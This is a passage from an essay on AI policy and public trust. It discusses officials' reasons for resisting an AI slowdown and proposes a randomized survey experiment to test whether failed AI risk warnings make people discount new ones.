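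These American measures all concern what a person or a foreign state might do with a powerful model, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has taken up the warning about loss of control. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He intends to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. A speech and a plan for a summit are weak evidence of belief, and a bill that cost British companies money would be stronger evidence.

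### The reasons officials gave for not acting

President Trump resists a slowdown and has dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, attribute his resistance to concern that China would gain an advantage. This reason has nothing to do with failed warnings. A president could believe everything Amodei says about swarms of agents and still refuse to slow down because Chinese swarms would be worse. The model of two competing laboratories predicts the same behaviour, since whoever takes precautions first may lose the race.

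The public seems to give competition with China less weight. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called it a highly important aim of AI policy, while eight in ten said so of human control. The poll also found that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

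After the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan dismissed the "doomers", citing a failed forecast of when AGI would arrive. This is the third sign of discounting, and the best example among officials. But ten months later the administration they had been advising was taking models off the market, so their scepticism did not keep the government from acting. The two advisers may have changed their minds, other officials may have overruled them, or the two may never have thought that a wrong date for AGI counted against a warning about hacking.

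Two months after his remark about GPT-5, Sacks accused Anthropic in a post on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Like Karpf, though much less politely, Sacks was attacking motives, and he could have made the same accusation if every previous AI warning had come true.

Officials don't always give their real reasons. One who privately thinks that AI researchers raise false alarms may find it more respectable to talk about China, and one who worries about offending donors may prefer to talk about GPT-5. Historians know what Cavendish-Bentinck thought in 1943 because he wrote it down for his colleagues. Until similar papers come out of Washington, public statements show only that officials have cited failed AI forecasts at least once and that the president's reported reason for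 resisting a slowdown is different.

### An experiment that could test the effect

None of these polls asked people whether they remembered a failed AI warning, so nobody can compare the people who remember one with everyone else. Adding the question would help only a little. Americans who live with tornado warnings have almost no idea how many are false, and people's memories of AI warnings are probably no better. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who hears about a failure. No published experiment seems to have shown people failed AI warnings and then given them a new one, but such an experiment would not be hard to run.

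Researchers could randomly assign people in a large national sample to read one of four short, accurate articles. The first would describe honest warnings that failed, such as those about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections. The second would describe the withdrawn paper that blamed AI for 80 percent of ransomware attacks. The third would describe a warning that outside tests largely confirmed, such as Anthropic's about Mythos. The fourth would explain how language models work without mentioning any warnings. Everyone would then read the same new warning, for example that criminals will be able to use an upcoming model to shut down hospital networks.

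The new warning would vary in two ways, also at random. Half of the participants would get it from an AI company, and the other half from a professor with no ties to one. Half of each group would also learn that a government laboratory had tested the model and seen it break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network. To measure belief, priority and action separately, the experiment would then ask participants to state the chance that the warning was true, rank the danger among other public problems, and decide how much of a small cash bonus to give to a fund for hospital security.

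This design could distinguish discounting from reasonable doubt, which the field studies of tornado warnings could not. A reader who has just learned that AI companies have been wrong should give less weight to a company's untested warning, but has hardly any reason to doubt a professor's warning that the government has tested. If belief in the professor's warning also fell sharply, that would be discounting, and of the damaging sort in which people stop trusting a whole kind of claim. If belief fell only in the company's warning, the loss of trust would mostly be limited to the companies that had been wrong.

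If about half of readers believe the warning, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people for each article, or about 6,300 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points. To detect a drop of that size just among those who read the professor's tested warning, they would need four times as many.

Researchers could extend the design to lies, which should reduce trust in later warnings more than mistakes do. Nobody has found a prominent AI warning that its author knew to be false, so researchers would have to invent one and tell participants at the end that it was invented, or use a real fabrication from another field, such as Curveball's story about Iraqi germ laboratories. They could also show participants a failed warning about misuse and then a new one about loss of control, to test whether the first failure makes people doubt the second warning.

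Participants should answer the questions again a month later, because a reminder of old failures just before a new warning will probably have its greatest effect within minutes. Koestler's soldiers changed their minds within a week. But one article is much less exposure than seven years of headlines, so repeated false alarms might still have an effect even if researchers found none after a month.
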